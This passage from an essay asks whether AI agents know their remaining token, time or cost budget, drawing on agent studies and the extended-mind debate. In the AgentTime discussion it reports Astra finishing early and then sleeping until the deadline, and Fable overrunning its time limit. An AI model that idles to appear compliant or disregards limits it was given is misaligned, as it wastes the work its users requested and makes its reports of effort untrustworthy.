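where $\hat{c}$ is the estimated length of the next prompt and 512 tokens are set aside for the reply. With a budget of 1,532 tokens, a run that has spent 800 and needs a 300-token prompt stops there, because the sum is 1,612.

The ledger tracks token use, and the harness uses it for a single purpose, like the governor that slows a hot processor. The model has no information about the cap. If two runs have the same text so far but different caps, the model is in the same state in both, so its behavior can't depend on how many tokens remain. With the cap, the agent repaired 53.5% of the programs, down from 73.5% without it, and the tokens used per successful repair fell from 13,720 to 1,179. This effect doesn't show that the model knew about the cap, because a cap can end a run whether or not the model has any information about it. "The agent knows that it is running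 out of tokens" is false if "the agent" means this model, and at best a metaphor if it means the harness.

### A running figure in the text

Some developers tell the model how much of its budget is left. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes this for the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to at once, including what it is writing. Anthropic's software inserts the total into each request and adds an update after each tool call, for example that the model has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Claude Sonnet 5 and a few older models receive these updates, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do not. "Claude knows how much room it has left" may therefore be true of one model and false of its successor, for reasons unrelated to either model's ability.

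In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude to use this figure precisely, and compared working without it to competing in a cooking show without a clock. It gave no measurements. The figure goes out of date between tool calls. A model that reads "165,000 remaining" and then reasons for 30,000 tokens has 135,000 left, but the latest update still shows 165,000.

For newer models, a developer can set a budget for a whole task, and the model then receives a countdown that changes as it works. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent with 100,000 tokens that checks a program for security problems. The agent uses 5,000 tokens to plan and issue a command, receives 2,800 tokens of results, uses another 4,000, receives 1,200, and writes a report of 6,000:

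$$100{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 2{,}800 - 4{,}000 - 1{,}200 - 6{,}000 = 81{,}000$$

The countdown includes each piece of text only once, although the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. It therefore represents how much new text the agent can still handle, not how much money is left.

This figure can be wrong. If the developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, Anthropic's servers can no longer count the tokens the agent used on them, so the developer has to supply the number left. An agent that has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens should see 83,000, but if the developer forgets, the countdown goes back to 128,000. Anthropic also calls the budget a soft hint, which the model may exceed to finish an action. A separate limit on the length of each response cuts the model off even in the middle of an action.

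The inserted figure tracks the balance because the harness updates it. Establishing that the model uses the figure is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After every tool result, some agents also saw how many of each they had used and had left. Those agents scored 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. With only 10 searches and 10 visits, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of one set correctly with this display and 10.3% without it. Without the display, ten times the budget raised its score only to 12.6%.

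But the agents that saw the balance also received advice about how to behave at different budget levels and a repeated instruction to make the best use of their resources. The improvement might have come from the advice, or just from having more text in the prompt. Nabi and colleagues controlled for the second possibility with a placebo, a neutral sentence about the task being one of a batch of evaluations. Each row shows the result of 544 runs:

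| Cap of 1,532 tokens? | Added sentence | Programs repaired | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Under the cap, the agent did better when told its budget than when told nothing, but it did slightly better still when given a neutral sentence. The 2.8-point difference between the two sentences could easily be chance. In a smaller test, a countdown at every turn did no better than a neutral line at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%).

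This is good evidence that the budget's meaning made little difference to that agent, but weaker evidence that models can't use such figures, because the agent had few decisions that a budget could affect. It had to submit a complete program at each turn, and the cap allowed about two attempts. The main model was also fairly small, with openly available parameters. A search agent has more choices, such as whether to follow a promising lead or check an answer it already has.

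Other experiments give mixed results. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. It reports that agents often did much better when they saw the remaining time at each turn than when they learned only the limit at the start. When the limit was a number of turns, which an agent can count in the conversation, agents nearly always reached a deal. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) varied the budget in the prompt and found that agents' choices changed only slightly, and sometimes in the wrong direction. It adds that an agent can stay within its budget without using the budget to guide its decisions, just as someone with simple tastes can live within her income without looking at her bank balance.

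### An estimate without a figure

An agent can sometimes work out its balance from other numbers. One set of prompts in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives an agent \$10,000, a price per tool call and the number of calls it has made. At \$50 a call, an agent that has made 120 calls has enough for

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 50 \times 120}{50} = 80$$

more. Another set of prompts simply states the number of calls left. An agent that behaves the same way with both has combined the figures correctly, which is a modest kind of flexible use.

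Elapsed time is harder. A model's input consists of tokens, and *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that tokens carry no record of how long they took to produce. The same thousand tokens may take five seconds on one machine and a minute on another. As with sampling temperature, the model can infer elapsed time only from its text.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had taken over tasks they had just finished. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With a tool that reported elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. Without it, they could still do well by reading timestamps and the recorded durations of tool calls. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, up from 1.07, and the other two agents' estimates by a factor of about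 2.6. So the agents had mostly been getting the time from their own records. An agent can still know something this way, just as a man can know he has a fever by reading a thermometer.

Agents also estimate poorly how much they still need to spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing tasks without a limit, then replayed each record up to a given step. They told the model what it had spent so far and asked it to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. They tested five models on four kinds of task, and in all twenty combinations the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72% of a set of software problems, but when it succeeded, the true remaining cost fell inside its range only 30% of the time.

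On tasks that eventually failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and usually predicted failure only in the last 20%. They had a correct figure for their spending throughout, but they lacked a good estimate of $R$, without which they couldn't use the balance to decide whether to stop.

### Stating the limit and missing it

An agent may also have the relevant figure and fail to act on it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set time. In one run, Fable had 1.25 minutes for a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking a clock, said it was checking to keep to the requested 1.25 minutes, and answered 15 minutes after it began.

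Fable had the time limit right but may have been wrong about how much time it had used, since on questions like this it started counting from its first look at the clock. If so, it had a false belief about the time spent, rather than failing to act on a true one. But that would explain only part of the overrun, because Fable took another five minutes after looking, which was four times the entire limit.

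The full experiment included 222 tasks, each with three different time limits. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long on the same task and Fable only 1.9 times. But Fable wasn't simply ignoring the limit, because on open-ended tasks, such as improving a program that can always be faster, it worked more than eight times as long, judging from its figures. On the other tasks it mostly stopped when it had finished. This suggests that Fable gave the time limit less weight than completing the task, and that its results reflect its priorities as much as its knowledge.

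Conversely, an agent can use a figure in a way that helps nobody. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks with tools, and in 14 of them it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. Sleeping wasted time that Astra had been asked to spend working, but it shows that the time affected what Astra did.

Leaving a budget unspent is also ambiguous. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their tokens, computing budget and deadline at any time. Both ended with more than half of one budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours early. Its designers thought a human researcher might have kept improving the paper. But a budget is normally a limit, so an agent that believes its work is finished has no reason to spend the rest. The researchers suspect that agents don't realise how much they can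 do in a few hours. That would again be a mistake about something other than how much of the budget is left.

An agent that seems not to have followed its plan may have made its mistake later. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated laboratory work, agents wrote a plan before each run. They lost marks on 11 decisions that their plans had stated in full. In 9 of these cases, the agent had done what it planned and then misread its results or reported them badly.

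The clearest failures to use a figure come from a study of time passing between messages. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up, such as a share price, and the user asks about it again later. People judged whether the agent should look it up again or rely on its earlier result. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed and scored 18 models by

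$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{looked up when it should}}{\text{cases where it should}} + \frac{\text{didn't when it shouldn't}}{\text{cases where it shouldn't}}\right)$$

A model scores 50% if it always looks things up or never does. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models looked things up more often whether or not they should have, so they were responding more to the presence of timestamps than to the length of the gap. Stating the gap outright made little difference.

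Some models in that study wrote out their reasoning first, and fewer than 4% of these passages contained a timestamp. The smaller models sometimes contradicted themselves. One with 1.7 billion parameters concluded that it should answer directly but called a tool anyway in 25% of cases, compared with about 2% for the three largest models in the same family. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and further training on examples of people's preferences greatly improved the ones that received it, so training might close much of the gap. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds elapsed time to a model as a number outside its visible text.

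An agent that shows such a gap once may still know its balance, particularly if it was mistaken about something else or gave another goal more weight. A woman who knows that her train leaves at six can still miss it because she stayed for one more drink. We still say she knew, because the belief shows up in her other behaviour. She keeps looking at the door, turns down a starter, and phones her sister when she realises she'll be late.

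It's different if the figure affects only what the agent says. An agent that answers "20,000 tokens" when asked, but plans, searches and stops exactly as it would with 200,000, uses its remaining budget no more than a talking thermometer uses the temperature. To test this, we can change only the number in the agent's text and look at several of its decisions. With less left, it should skip optional checks, choose tools that use fewer tokens and start its report sooner. If it does none of these things even when it has good reason to, saying that it knows its remaining budget means little more than that it can repeat the number.

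### Otto's notebook

An agent with a budget tool has no figure for its balance in its text until it calls the tool. But if someone asks a man with a watch whether he knows the time, he will probably say yes and then look. In the same sense, the agent might know its balance before it calls the tool, rather than only being able to find it out.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a way of taking his "yes" seriously in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled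 it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers didn't think that every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind. Otto's notebook meets three conditions: he always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it's relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads there, as Inga accepts what she remembers. They considered a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, but doubted that belief requires it.

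A budget tool easily satisfies the condition of ready access, since one short call returns the figure (though the call uses a little of the budget it measures). An agent that takes the result as its balance without further checks satisfies the condition of automatic acceptance. Constancy is harder to satisfy, because the agent must not only have the tool available but also consult it whenever the balance matters, as Otto consults his notebook whenever the address matters. Fable could have checked the clock at any point during its first ten minutes on the 75-second question, but it didn't, so it did not know the time.

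The balance also changes with every step, whereas the museum stays on 53rd Street. An agent that looked an hour ago can't rely on what it saw, so it has to check before each decision that the balance might affect, or keep track of its spending between checks. If it does this dependably, it will act each time as if it already knew the balance, and Clark and Chalmers's argument gives a reason to say that it did. The same applies to a tool that reads the processor's temperature. A ledger or register already holds the value before the agent calls the tool. A web search is less like the notebook, because the agent usually hasn't stored the answer anywhere and may have to choose between several.

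The best-known objection comes from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse what affects a mind with what is part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they illustrate this with the bimetallic strip in a thermostat. The strip's expansion depends closely on the air in the room, but the air isn't part of the expansion. Similarly, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without containing any of it. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he learns the address when he looks it up.

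Clark and Chalmers can fairly reply that their argument never rested on the connection alone. The notebook counts because of its role in what Otto does, and the air has no such role in the strip. But their conclusion then depends on how closely an external resource's role matches that of memory. For a tool that an agent decides to call, the match is often poor. The agent may reason about whether to check, forget to check, or judge that checking would use too many tokens. "It knows where to look" then predicts its behaviour better than "it knows its balance", because it also explains what the agent does when it hasn't looked.

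### The model or the whole system?

The objection is weaker when the harness has already put the figure in the text. A language model keeps almost nothing from one call to the next except what the harness sends back to it. The user's name, the agent's plan and the results of its last search all reach the model as text. If nothing in that text can be part of what the agent knows, the agent can't know anything that has happened since its task began. One could accept that conclusion, but it would deny the agent knowledge of far more than its budget.

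| Arrangement | What tracks the balance | What uses it | Best candidate for the knower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden counter | The harness's ledger | The harness, to stop the agent | None |
| Figure in the text | The ledger, and the text while it is up to date | The model, if its decisions vary with the figure | The model together with its text |
| Model's own estimate | Clues in the text, and perhaps activations | The model | The model together with its text, if the estimate is reliable |
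| Tool on request | The ledger or clock | The model, after a call | The model with the tool, if it dependably checks; otherwise the model after the call |

The harness and the model together make up the agent, but they contribute different things, and calling the whole system the knower in every row would hide that. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, the difference in how closely they followed a requested time still depended mostly on the model. Even when the harness supplies a perfect clock, the network largely determines what the agent does with it.

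The case of the developer who forgot to pass on the balance shows why the whole system is too large a unit to treat as the knower. Her program may still have a log recording that the agent spent 45,000 of its 128,000 tokens. The correct balance, 83,000, is then available in the system, but the countdown gives 128,000, and the agent plans around that. If the whole system were the knower, we would have to say that it knew it had 83,000 tokens left while it made every decision as if it had 128,000. It makes more sense to say that the agent was wrong about its balance and that the right number was in a log it never read.
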